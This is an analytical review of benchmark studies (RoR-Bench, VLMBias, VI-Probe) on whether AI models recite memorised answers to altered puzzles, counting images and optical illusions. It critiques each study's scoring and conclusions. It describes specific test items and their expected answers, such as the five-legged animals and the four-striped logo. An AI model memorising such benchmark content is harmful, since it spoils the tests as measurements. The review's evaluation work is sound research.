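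Puzzles without a solution were especially hard. RoR-Bench has 32 of these in its text half, including one that asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. No model recognised more than 14% of them as unsolvable. With the "Forced Correct" prompt and an example of another unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5 improved from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3.1% to 11.3%. These puzzles make up a fifth of the text half and lower the overall scores slightly. Without them, o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered text puzzles instead of 30%.

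The last experiment tested six models with the *Thousand Character Classic*, a Chinese poem, placed before the puzzles. Changes in accuracy on the altered puzzles ranged from −2.9 to +6.7 points, with no consistent direction.

### Three candidate causes

Yan and colleagues used the poem to test their first candidate cause, dispersed attention, in which a model gives too little weight to the few words that have changed. They reasoned that a long irrelevant text should then make the problem worse, but it did not. This test is indirect, because a model may easily ignore a poem unrelated to the puzzle and still give too much weight to the puzzle's familiar parts.

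The second candidate explanation is over-alignment, meaning that training to serve ordinary users makes a model answer the usual question even when the user asked a different one. The 12 answers in which o1 partly noticed the change but assumed something else support this, as does the improvement from the "Forced Correct" prompt. The researchers think over-alignment is only part of the explanation, partly because the prompt helped about as much (5.06 points) as showing the original puzzle (5.16 points), which contains no instruction.

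However, the first of those figures is an average over all 25 sets of text scores, while the second covers only the nine leading models. For those nine, the prompt added about 7.9 points and the original puzzle 5.2. For all 25, the figures are 5.1 and 2.7. The prompt helped more than the original puzzle in both groups, so over-alignment may matter somewhat more than the researchers suggest, but it still doesn't explain most of the gap.

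Yan and colleagues consider the third candidate, overfitting to familiar solutions, the main cause. Under this explanation, a model has seen the standard puzzle many times in training but never the altered one, so it applies the only solution it has learned. They reach this explanation largely by elimination and present it as a hypothesis. They did not measure how well a model remembered each original puzzle. Fascendini and colleagues did so for their riddles, so their study provides more direct evidence.

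The list also omits an obvious possible cause for the image puzzles, that a model cannot make out the relevant detail. None of the experiments on causes used images, so the hypothesis about familiar solutions is much better supported for the boat and the cars than for the diamonds.

### Tests of newer models

In June 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested ten reasoning models on the altered text puzzles in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* and found an average score of 28.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.0% and o3 scored 26.0%, so models newer than o1 had made little or no progress on these puzzles. They did not test the image puzzles or the original text puzzles, so their study adds no new measurements of the gap between original and altered scores.

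In another condition, the prompt included the official answer along with the puzzle. The models' answers then matched it 84.8% of the time on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched only 70.3% of the time. Some models may have repeated a remembered solution despite being given a different answer. They may also have had good reason to reject some official answers, such as the 20 seconds for the thief.

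There appear to be no published RoR-Bench scores for any model released in 2026. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a similar test with images, suggests that newer models differ greatly. It compares accuracy on images that fit common sense with accuracy on images that contradict it. On yes/no questions in March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on the ordinary images and 63.7% on the contradictory ones, a gap of about 30 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such gap, scoring 87.7% and 90.3%, but it did have a gap of about 7 points on multiple-choice questions.

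## VLMBias: counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Most of RoR-Bench's image puzzles have only two possible answers, so recitation looks the same as a bad guess. Counting questions have more than one possible wrong answer. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has given the usual number of legs, while one that answers "six" has miscounted. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark made up mainly of such counting questions.

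### Seven subjects

The animals are 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Five car and shoe logos have extra rings, points, prongs, stripes or curves. Twenty national flags appear once with an extra star or stripe and once with one missing. The starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) either lack a piece or have one piece swapped for another. The empty boards of chess, xiangqi, Go and Sudoku have a row or column too many or too few. Six optical illusions appear in both original and altered form, and models answer a yes/no question about them instead of counting.

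For the seventh subject, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises steadily from the edge to the centre, then changed one cell. The grids do not test memory of anything published, so a model that gives the number the pattern predicts must have inferred it from the neighbouring cells rather than recited it.

The benchmark has 1,392 images, made up of 464 different pictures at three sizes each. Of the 464 pictures, 66 are unaltered illusions and the other 398 are altered.

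Programs drew the abstract subjects, and image generators drew the animals and logos. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side, then added a leg in the middle of the body. It made four attempts per animal. The researchers threw out pictures that did not have exactly one extra leg and kept the best of the rest, which left 91 animals.

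### One item from start to finish

The four-striped Adidas logo was one of o4-mini's suggestions for small changes to famous logos. GPT-4o then drew a white Adidas-style football boot with four stripes instead of three. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, counted the four stripes correctly on a plain white background. To make the test harder, the researchers put the logo where people usually see it. They gave the boot image to an image generator and instructed it to show an athlete playing football in the boot, keeping the four stripes.

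The same procedure with three shoe colours and four sports produced 12 Adidas pictures. The researchers checked that each logo had the right number of stripes, that the shoe was clearly visible and that the logo looked natural on it.

Each model had to answer three questions about the picture. The first asks how many visible white stripes the logo on the left shoe has, and the second asks the model to count them. For both, the correct answer is four and the default answer is three. The third asks whether the logos are Adidas logos, and the official answer is no.

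The counting questions do not mention Adidas, and the questions about Nike shoes refer to "stylized curves" instead of swooshes. Vo and colleagues chose this neutral wording because many earlier tests put the expected fact into a yes/no question. When a model gave the expected answer in those tests, the wording might have misled it as much as the picture did.

In one example from the paper, all five models tested counted three stripes on the ordinary logo. On the altered one, only OpenAI's o3 correctly counted four. All five still called it an Adidas logo, which isn't clearly wrong, because a person might describe the shoe as an Adidas shoe with a faulty or counterfeit logo. The matching question about animals, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", isn't ambiguous in this way. Across all subjects, the models answered the third question correctly for 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the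 altered ones, but some of the answers marked wrong are debatable.

### Scores by subject

In 2025, Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first used 66 unaltered images to check that the models knew the subjects, and all five scored 100%. On the benchmark, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy on the first two questions, with a bias rate of 75.70%.

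| Subject | Correct | Default answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 1.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 4.3% |
| Illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 34.1% |

A model that always gave the default answer would get every counting question wrong and half of the illusions right, for an average of about 7%. The models' actual averages ranged from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the default answer for every altered animal. The models differed most clearly on the chess pieces, where o3 and o4-mini got more than 40% right and the two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got about 9%.

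The headline averages need a correction because they include the unaltered illusions. The models got 78.02% of those right and only 23.74% of the altered ones. Excluding the unaltered illusions lowers the overall accuracy to about 13%. The published bias rate for illusions apparently counts every wrong answer, including those about unaltered illusions, since it and the accuracy add up to almost exactly 100%. If it counted only default answers to altered illusions, the overall bias rate would rise to about 80%.

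For the illusions, the models earned their perfect score on unaltered images by naming the illusion and stating the usual question and answer. When they had to answer the question itself, GPT-4.1 got 92% of the originals right, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 43%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only model to do better on the altered illusions, with 66%, but its answers hardly depended on the alteration. It rejected the textbook answer for 57% of the originals and 66% of the altered versions, so its higher score is weak evidence that it relied more on the image. For each of the other four models, the two rates differed by less than three points. All five models therefore mostly kept to a preferred answer, which for Claude was the opposite of the textbook one. A test with graded illusions, like the one in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, can show whether a larger alteration would have changed their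 answers.

### What the bias rate excludes

The bias rate is good evidence against the simplest objection, that VLMs are just bad at counting. A model that counts badly should sometimes answer too high and sometimes too low, but on the animals, more than 96% of answers were either the right number or the usual one.

A model might still tend to miss one element when counting. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, and every altered logo except Maserati's has exactly one extra element, so missing one would produce the default answer on these items. But half of the altered flags have lost a star or stripe, and a model that missed another would answer two below the usual number. Consistent undercounting could therefore give the default answer on only about half of the flags, but the models gave it on 89%. The Maserati logo provides a smaller check. The altered version has five prongs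 instead of three, so a model that missed one would answer four, but in the printed example all five models answered three.

The bias rate does not rule out poor perception, because a model that misses the fifth leg would also answer "four". Vo and colleagues ran further experiments relevant to this question.

### The same details without the scene

To test whether a familiar scene prompts the default answer, the researchers cut the logos out of their surroundings, cropped the animal pictures to the legs, and redrew the abstract subjects so that they no longer resembled the originals. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. An inability to count the details therefore cannot explain all of the original failures.

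However, the bias rate fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21. When the models stopped giving the usual number, they gave another wrong answer about half the time. These other errors rose from about 7% of all answers to 27%. For o4-mini, they made up 39% of answers, more than were correct.

This fits a mixture of causes. The prior determines which wrong answer a model gives, but weak counting would keep its accuracy low even without the prior. How much each cause contributes is uncertain because the edits did more than remove the scene. For example, a crop around the legs also makes them a larger part of the picture, which could help a model detect them regardless of what it remembers about dogs.

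### Reading the leg count from the encoder

Information about the extra leg might also be lost before the image reaches the language model. To check, Vo and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal numbers. They took the output of the visual encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM with openly available weights, and averaged it into a single list of 1,152 numbers per image. Without changing the VLM, they trained the probe to tell four legs from five on 5,598 mammal pictures and tested it on 696 others.

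The probe was right 95.26% of the time. The full VLM was right 49.71% of the time on the same task, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A probe on the language model's last layer still scored 89.08%, so the language model also retained information about the extra leg. For this model, the result rules out the explanation that the encoder discards the altered detail.

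Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected, but one of their controls makes that less certain. They repeated the experiment with four or five plain rectangles, about which the model should have no strong expectation. The probe on the last layer scored 100%, but the full VLM scored only 65.52%. Evidently, a model can fail to use information that a trained classifier can read, even when the image shows no familiar animal. The VLM still scored higher on rectangles than on animals, which suggests that familiarity makes the problem worse.

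The probe may also have detected traces of image editing. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew the normal animals first and added the fifth leg in a second step, so signs of that edit could distinguish the two groups without any leg counting. The rectangles avoid this problem, but they are much easier to tell apart than the animals. LLaVA-OneVision-S is also not one of the five models in the main test, and those models' encoders are not public.

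The researchers also looked at attention in another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Attention weights determine how much each image patch contributes to the next word. In one case, the model put strong weight on all five rings of an altered Audi logo but still answered that there were four. This example is only an illustration, and tracing the activations that cause an answer is a more direct test.

### Brand names and warnings

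To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers added the subject's name in a strip above the picture without changing the picture itself. The four-striped shoe, for example, had the word "Adidas" above it. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. Difficulty seeing the stripes cannot explain the drop, because they were as easy to count as before.

The effect looks small partly because most scores were already low. Names in the question had a similar average effect on the two models tested, but o4-mini's score on the chess pieces fell from 44% to 16%. Its score on animals started at 0.18%, so it could hardly fall.

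Changing the instructions helped little. Telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge and to answer only from the image raised their average score by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised the score on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%. Yan and colleagues had also found that a general instruction to take the puzzle literally helped only modestly.

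Examples worked better for one model. Before each animal question, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one ordinary four-legged animal and one five-legged animal, both labelled. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%, and o4-mini sometimes disputed the labels. Adding a hint that the animal had "an unusual number of legs" raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 60.81%. That score may overstate how well it counted, because a model that has just seen a five-legged example can guess "five" from the hint.

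o4-mini's results with the hint are more informative. Its bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy only reached 8.30%, so nearly four in five of its answers were wrong numbers other than the default. Since o4-mini still could not count the legs after the hint had removed most of its default answers, recitation alone cannot explain its original score of nearly zero.

A comparison of two pictures supports the same conclusion. When the researchers showed the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the five models correctly said no in only 11.76% of cases. A model can answer that question without knowing how many legs a dog has. When the models answered wrongly, they may have assumed that both animals had the normal number, but they may equally have failed to detect the difference.

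### Longer reasoning and image tools

Vo and colleagues also sorted the answers of o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4 by the length of the reasoning before them. As the reasoning grew longer, accuracy rose from a low level to a peak of about 40% and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. o3 did no extended reasoning on 36% of the questions.

The researchers attribute the decline to overthinking. But they did not set how long a model reasoned, and a model may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for it. In that case, the difficulty would explain both the long reasoning and the errors. The comparison does show that moving away from the default answer and finding the right one are separate steps.

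Tools that crop and enlarge an image could help with the second step. Through the ChatGPT website, o4-mini had access to such tools, and its accuracy on the largest images was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without them. It used them on only 29.66% of the questions. When it did, its accuracy averaged 51.59% across the subjects, but those questions may have been easier, since o4-mini selected when to use the tools.

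On logos, o4-mini used its tools for about 11% of the questions and got 68.75% of those right, far above its usual score. On animals, it used them for about 40% of the questions and got only 8.33% of those right. Enlarging the images seems to have helped a lot with logos but hardly at all with counting legs.

### Larger models and models trained to count

If the errors come from memorised facts, larger models may make more of them, because they generally remember more. The researchers compared two sizes of two open models. The bias rate rose from 59% in the smaller Pixtral to 72% in the larger one, and from 53% to 68% in Qwen2.5-VL. The larger Pixtral was slightly more accurate than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen was slightly less accurate. The larger models gave the usual number in place of other wrong answers. This fits the memory explanation, but two pairs of models are too few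 to establish a trend.

Models trained to point at objects provide the strongest evidence that the details are countable. Moondream-2B, which has only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), marks each object it finds, and the researchers counted the marks. It got 74.36% of the altered animals right, against 2.12% for the five leading models. The two Molmo models got 83% and 90% when they pointed to the objects. The fifth leg is therefore visible enough for a VLM to find if it searches for the legs one by one.

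Moondream scored 0% on the patterned grids, and the three pointing models averaged 36.02% across all subjects. The two Molmo models could answer with or without pointing. They pointed for 63% of the questions that began with "Count" but only 39% of those that began with "How many", and they were about 16 percentage points more accurate on the "Count" questions. For the five leading models, accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the two wordings.

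Training can also have a narrow effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the VLMBias animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on the other subjects. The models had probably learned something about legs rather than a general habit of checking the image.

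### Small logos, human viewers and image generators

A serious objection to the car logo results is that the altered details may have been too small for the models to make out. The five models got 0.44% of the car logos right, compared with 17.57% of the larger shoe logos, and the paper's captions include a request to zoom in. Vo and colleagues answer that image size made little difference, because average accuracy rose only from 15.43% on the smallest images to 18.28% on the largest. However, a logo takes up the same small share of the image at every size. The high bias rate for logos does not rule out the objection either, since a model that cannot make out a fourth point on a Mercedes star would reasonably be expected to answer three.

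In an online study, 78 participants saw pictures for 0.2 to 2 seconds and then chose an answer from a list. On the altered animals, they got 50% right after 0.2 seconds and 93.75% after two seconds. Vo and colleagues summarise human accuracy as about 45% to 96%, but the upper figure seems to combine original and altered pictures. With the shortest viewing time, people gave the usual number of legs in about a third of cases, so they, like models, can rely on expectation after a brief glance.

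The study rules out the objection that the extra legs are too ambiguous to count. It doesn't show how people would do on the other six subject categories. The missing results for car logos matter most because the visibility of those items is most in doubt.

Another concern is that the image generators have the same priors as the models under test. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. If such pictures had stayed in the test set, correct answers would have been marked wrong. Manual checks make this less likely, as does the fact that the pointing models and human viewers found the extra legs. Generated pictures could also be easier or harder for models from the same company as the generator. GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini got slightly more of the GPT-4o-made logos right than the other two models, but all five scored below 10%.

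Programs drew the flags, chess pieces and game boards, which is the best answer to both concerns. The models still gave the default answer on 68% to 93% of those items, so the effect does not depend on generated photographs.

### From 17% to 80%

The conference version of the paper, published in 2026, adds two models from the second half of 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Most of GPT-5's advantage came from the chess pieces, on which it scored 84.72%, but it scored only 4.76% on the animals.

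ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Seed models, has since reported much higher scores in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and on its *Seed2.0* web page. The table lists these scores beside the 2025 results.

| Model | Released | VLMBias score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 13.9% | Vo and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 16.6% | Vo and colleagues |
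| o4-mini | 2025 | 20.3% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 30.7% | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 21.4% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 28.0% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 50.6% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 42.8% | ByteDance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 73.5% | ByteDance |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 2026 | 77.4% | ByteDance |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 2026 | 80.6% | ByteDance |

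The increase is far too large to come from differences in scoring. For example, if ByteDance averaged over all images instead of over the seven subjects, the illusions would count for more, but the 2025 average would still have been only about 22% instead of 17%. Small differences between the two groups of scores are less reliable. The newest model in the table dates from late April 2026, so the table doesn't include the models that led the field by December.

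The cause of the improvement is less clear. ByteDance gives a single score per model, without bias rates or results by subject, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining errors are default answers or miscounts. The VLMBias pictures and answers have also been public since 2025, so developers may have trained their models on them or on similar pictures. The experiment with computer-drawn legs shows that even crude training material can raise the score on animals.

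New pictures are a better test of whether the improvement is general. *CounterCount* (May 2026) pairs ordinary and altered synthetic images of subjects with a well-known number of parts. Across 16 VLMs, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored close to 100%. Most of the models' wrong answers were again the usual number. When the researchers redirected the models' attention to the parts to be counted, the answers moved towards what the image showed. This supports the view that models often have the relevant visual information but give it too little weight. The best models may have scored much higher on the altered images than the 49.5% average.

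## VI-Probe: separating memory from weak eyesight

The VLMBias experiments suggest that memory and poor vision both cause errors on altered pictures, but they don't show how much each contributes to a particular model's score. Sun, Li and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, designed VI-Probe to separate these two causes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, published in June 2026, describes the benchmark and reports results for 15 models from 2025. VI-Probe returns to optical illusions and shows each of its 27 figures with and without the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion.

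### Every version of one figure

VI-Probe's drawings of the Ebbinghaus illusion show two orange circles, each surrounded by other circles called inducers. The question is "Are the two orange circles the same size?" and the default answer is yes. The matched controls show only the orange circles, and another version shows only the inducers. The scores in the table come from the paper's appendix.

| Version | What it shows | Right answer | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
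|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Equal circles with inducers | Same | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Altered | Unequal circles with inducers | Different | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Original control | Equal circles alone | Same | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Altered control | Unequal circles alone | Different | 83% | 80% | 95% |
| Inducers only | No orange circles | None (share answering "same") | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 recognised about four in five unequal pairs when the orange circles stood alone, but none when the surrounding circles were present. Both models could therefore detect most of the size differences, but something about the familiar figure stopped them from reporting any. Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error and never called the equal circles in the original figure the same size, so it was wrong about the picture but was not reciting the textbook answer.

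Each original has ten altered versions, graded from slight to obvious. On the dataset's web page, *VI Probe*, the strengths for the Müller-Lyer figure run from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5. They appear to be ratios between the two lines, with 1.0 missing because the lines would then be equal. If memory competes with vision, a model should answer correctly more often as the difference between the lines grows. If the model ignores the lines altogether, the size of the difference should not affect its answers.

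The dataset has 290 originals (ten or eleven drawings of each figure at different scales) and 2,900 altered images. Every original and altered image also has a control and a hinted version, which has marks or a grid drawn over the figure to help with the comparison, bringing the total to 9,570 images. Of the 27 figures, eleven concern size, seven colour and nine orientation, such as whether lines are straight or parallel.

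### Asking the opposite question

The default answer is yes for 25 of the 27 figures, so a model's tendency to agree could be mistaken for recitation, as with the Mach-band question in RoR-Bench. Sun and colleagues therefore ask two opposite questions about each image, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different lengths. They also ask a version with detailed instructions on how to compare.

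Let *a* be a model's answer to the plain question, *b* its answer to the opposite question, and *y* the right answer to the plain question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table defines three measures and gives the scores of three imaginary models on equal numbers of original and altered images.

| Measure | Share of images where | Always says "yes" | Always judges "same" | Tosses a coin each time |
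|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) | *b* = 1 − *a* | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) | *a* = *y* and *b* = 1 − *y* | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Template fixation index (TFI) | *b* = *a* | 100% | 0% | 50% |

TFI is 1 − PFC, and it detects when a model gives contradictory answers. Despite its name, it does not measure fixation on a remembered figure. A model that recites "they are the same" in reply to both questions says yes to one and no to the other, so its TFI is zero.

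PFC ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 85% for GPT-5-Mini. The Qwen model's answers were barely more consistent than coin tosses, so its other scores are weak evidence about either memory or vision. GPT-5 was consistent on 82.5% of the images, but many of its consistent answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues measure accuracy with PFA, so in all the scores below an image counts as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly.

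### The illusion multiplier

To separate memory from eyesight, the researchers compare the gap on the illusions with the gap on the controls. They call the ratio the illusion multiplier, *R*. If *A* stands for accuracy as a fraction, then

*R* = |*A*(original illusions) − *A*(altered illusions)| / (|*A*(original controls) − *A*(altered controls)| + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's score fell from 91.72% on the original illusions to 4.45% on the altered ones, a gap of 87.27 points. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a gap of 44.31 points. Its *R* is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so the gap was about twice as large when the inducers were present.

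Sun and colleagues interpret an *R* above 1 as "memory override", meaning the remembered answer prevails over what the image shows. They take a value near 1 as a sign that memory and perception compete, and a value below 1 as a sign of weak perception.

| Model (2025) | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average | Original controls | Altered controls | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 48.1% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
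| GPT-5-Mini | 87.2% | 9.0% | 48.1% | 93.5% | 30.4% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7% | 26.2% | 48.4% | 89.0% | 45.1% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 48.1% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 48.2% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.1% | 42.0% | 47.0% | 82.1% | 46.7% | 0.28 |
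| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 46.9% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 46.7% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.5% | 32.7% | 48.1% | 93.8% | 28.8% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 41.5% | 91.7% | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 23.9% | 42.5% | 88.3% | 19.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.2% | 17.8% | 36.5% | 83.8% | 20.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 18.2% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

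### Averages near 50%

Eleven of the 15 models average between 46% and 49% on the illusions, although their gaps range from slightly below zero to 87 points. Sun and colleagues point out that the averages look almost random and hide these differences. However, random guessing would score only 25%, because both answers have to be right.

As on RoR-Bench's image puzzles, a model whose answers don't depend on the alteration can average about 50% whatever its gap, though on VI-Probe it must also answer the two opposite questions consistently. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same average but very different gaps, so they may differ more in which answer they tend to give than in how well they compare the targets. Contradictory answers count as errors on both kinds of image, so a model that often contradicted itself could have been more sensitive to the alteration than its average suggests.

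The average also gives the 290 originals as much weight as the 2,900 altered images. If every illusion image counted equally, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 12%.

### Constant responders and competition

A constant responder would give the default answer to the controls too, so its gap would be 100 points with or without inducers. Its *R* would be almost exactly 1, which the researchers would interpret as competition between memory and perception, even though a constant responder doesn't use perception at all.

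Qwen3-VL-32B comes fairly close to this pattern. It scored 78% and 16% on the illusions and 89% and 24% on the controls, which gives an *R* of 0.96. Opus 4.1 has an *R* of 1.01 but did twice as well on the altered controls. Sun and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to weak perception and the Claude result to competition, but the two *R* values are too close to support different diagnoses. The standard error of Opus 4.1's *R* would be about 0.09 if all the images were independent, but they are variations on only 27 figures, so the real uncertainty is larger.

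Very low values of *R* are just as ambiguous. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have similar values, 0.12 and 0.13, but their scores changed in different ways. GPT-5-Nano's scores hardly changed on the illusions and rose by 10 points on the controls. The Qwen model's accuracy fell by 64 points on the controls but only 8 on the illusions, where it was already too low to fall much further. The paper describes these two falls as nearly identical, but identical falls would have given an *R* of 1.

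### Good eyesight makes *R* unstable

The denominator of *R* shrinks as a model does better on the altered controls, so *R* can change even when the model recites equally often. For example, a model that recites on every illusion has an illusion gap of 100 points. Its *R* is 2 if its accuracy falls by 50 points on the controls, about 10 if it falls by 10 points, and 1,000 if it doesn't fall at all.

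This affects the published results for single figures. On the Müller-Lyer figure, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 100% on the originals and 1% on the altered versions. On the altered controls, GPT-5 scored 55% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. For this figure alone, *R* is about 2 for GPT-5 and about 16 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's result is clearer evidence of recitation because the model could almost always tell the bare lines apart, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 recited eight times as much as GPT-5.

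The formula also discards the direction of each change. Across all the size figures, Haiku 4.5 scored 26% on the originals and 72% on the altered versions, where the textbook answer was wrong. On the controls, it fell from 91% to 78%. Its *R* for these figures is 3.6, higher than GPT-5's 2.4, even though Haiku 4.5 usually rejected the textbook answer. Over all 27 figures, its *R* is 0.23, which the researchers take as a sign that it relies on perception. The overall value is lower partly because reversed gaps on some figures cancel ordinary gaps on others.

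### How much the inducers cost

A simpler comparison uses only the altered images and subtracts accuracy on the illusions from accuracy on the controls, which shows how much accuracy a model loses when the inducers are present. GPT-5 loses 48 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29, Opus 4.1 22, GPT-5-Mini 21, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano 19 each. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5-Mini lose almost the same amount, although the researchers place them in different categories. The measure is less informative for models that already fail most of the controls, because they have little accuracy left to lose.

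For GPT-5, the comparison shows that both explanations matter. It failed 96% of the altered illusions, but it also failed 48% of the altered controls, which had no familiar pattern. If the images that are hard without inducers are also hard with them, about half of its failures on the illusions would have happened anyway. Its failure rate was 48 points higher with the inducers, which is good evidence that the familiar figure makes it perform much worse. Memory is the most likely cause, though inducers can also make lengths and sizes harder to compare.

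However, models sometimes fail the controls even when they can see the difference. Sun and colleagues told the models to set aside prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On the size figures, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the altered controls from 16% to 56%, while its score on the original controls stayed at 100%. The model could evidently detect many of the differences but had been answering "same" by default. Across all 15 models, the instruction raised accuracy on the altered controls by an average of about 9 points.

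The appendix has further evidence against a purely visual explanation for the Qwen models. The researchers plotted the internal representations (lists of numbers) that Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced for the size figures, and the representations formed clearly separate groups by strength of alteration. The researchers intended the plots as a check on the images, but the plots also suggest that information about the alteration reached the models. As with the LLaVA model in VLMBias, though, the models may not be able to use that information in their answers.

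The Qwen models differ from the others in how little the inducers changed their scores on altered images. Three of them scored 3 to 5 points higher on the altered illusions than on the altered controls. They usually answered "same" even without the inducers, so a famous illusion could hardly make them do so more often. The prior behind these errors may be a general expectation that two similar shapes are equal, like the one Shinozaki and colleagues suspected in Claude 3.5.

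### One value for 27 figures

Opus 4.1 is the researchers' main example of competition between memory and perception. On the altered Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, it almost always gave the default answer. It scored 3% on the altered Müller-Lyer images with arrowheads and 88% without them, and 0% on the altered Ebbinghaus images with the surrounding circles and 80% without them. Its overall scores, 28% on altered illusions and 49% on altered controls, look like a compromise between memory and perception, but there was no compromise on these two figures.

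The overall result may therefore be an average over some figures on which Opus 4.1 recites a remembered answer and others on which it does not. Competition between memory and perception within each figure would give a similar average. Scores for all 27 figures could distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives detailed results only for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures.

A model's accuracy can also vary widely on those two figures. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer images right, but 32% of the same unequal lines without arrowheads. The arrowheads helped it, perhaps by making the ends of the lines easier to locate. On the altered Ebbinghaus images, it scored 0% with the surrounding circles and 45% without them.

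### Stronger alterations

The graded images test more directly whether vision competes with memory. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however strong the alteration was. Opus 4.1's rose from 22% to 40% as the alteration became stronger, which the researchers take as a sign that a large enough difference could sometimes override its memory.

GPT-5's flat curve is convincing because it matches the model's 4.45% average across all strengths. The evidence that Opus 4.1's accuracy increases with strength is weaker. The paper gives its accuracy on the strongest alterations as 40% in one place and 18% in another. Opus 4.1 also got almost no answers right on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures at any strength, so any increase must come from other figures.

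Accuracy on the controls also reportedly fell as the alteration became stronger, from 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 70% to 20% for Opus 4.1. This is odd, because a larger difference between two bare lines should be easier to detect. The scale may explain it. If the strengths run from well below 1.0 to well above it, the differences are smallest in the middle, so a higher strength doesn't always mean a larger difference. The paper also reports a constant gap of about 62 points between GPT-5's two curves, which is impossible if one falls from 70% to 25% while the other stays below 5%.

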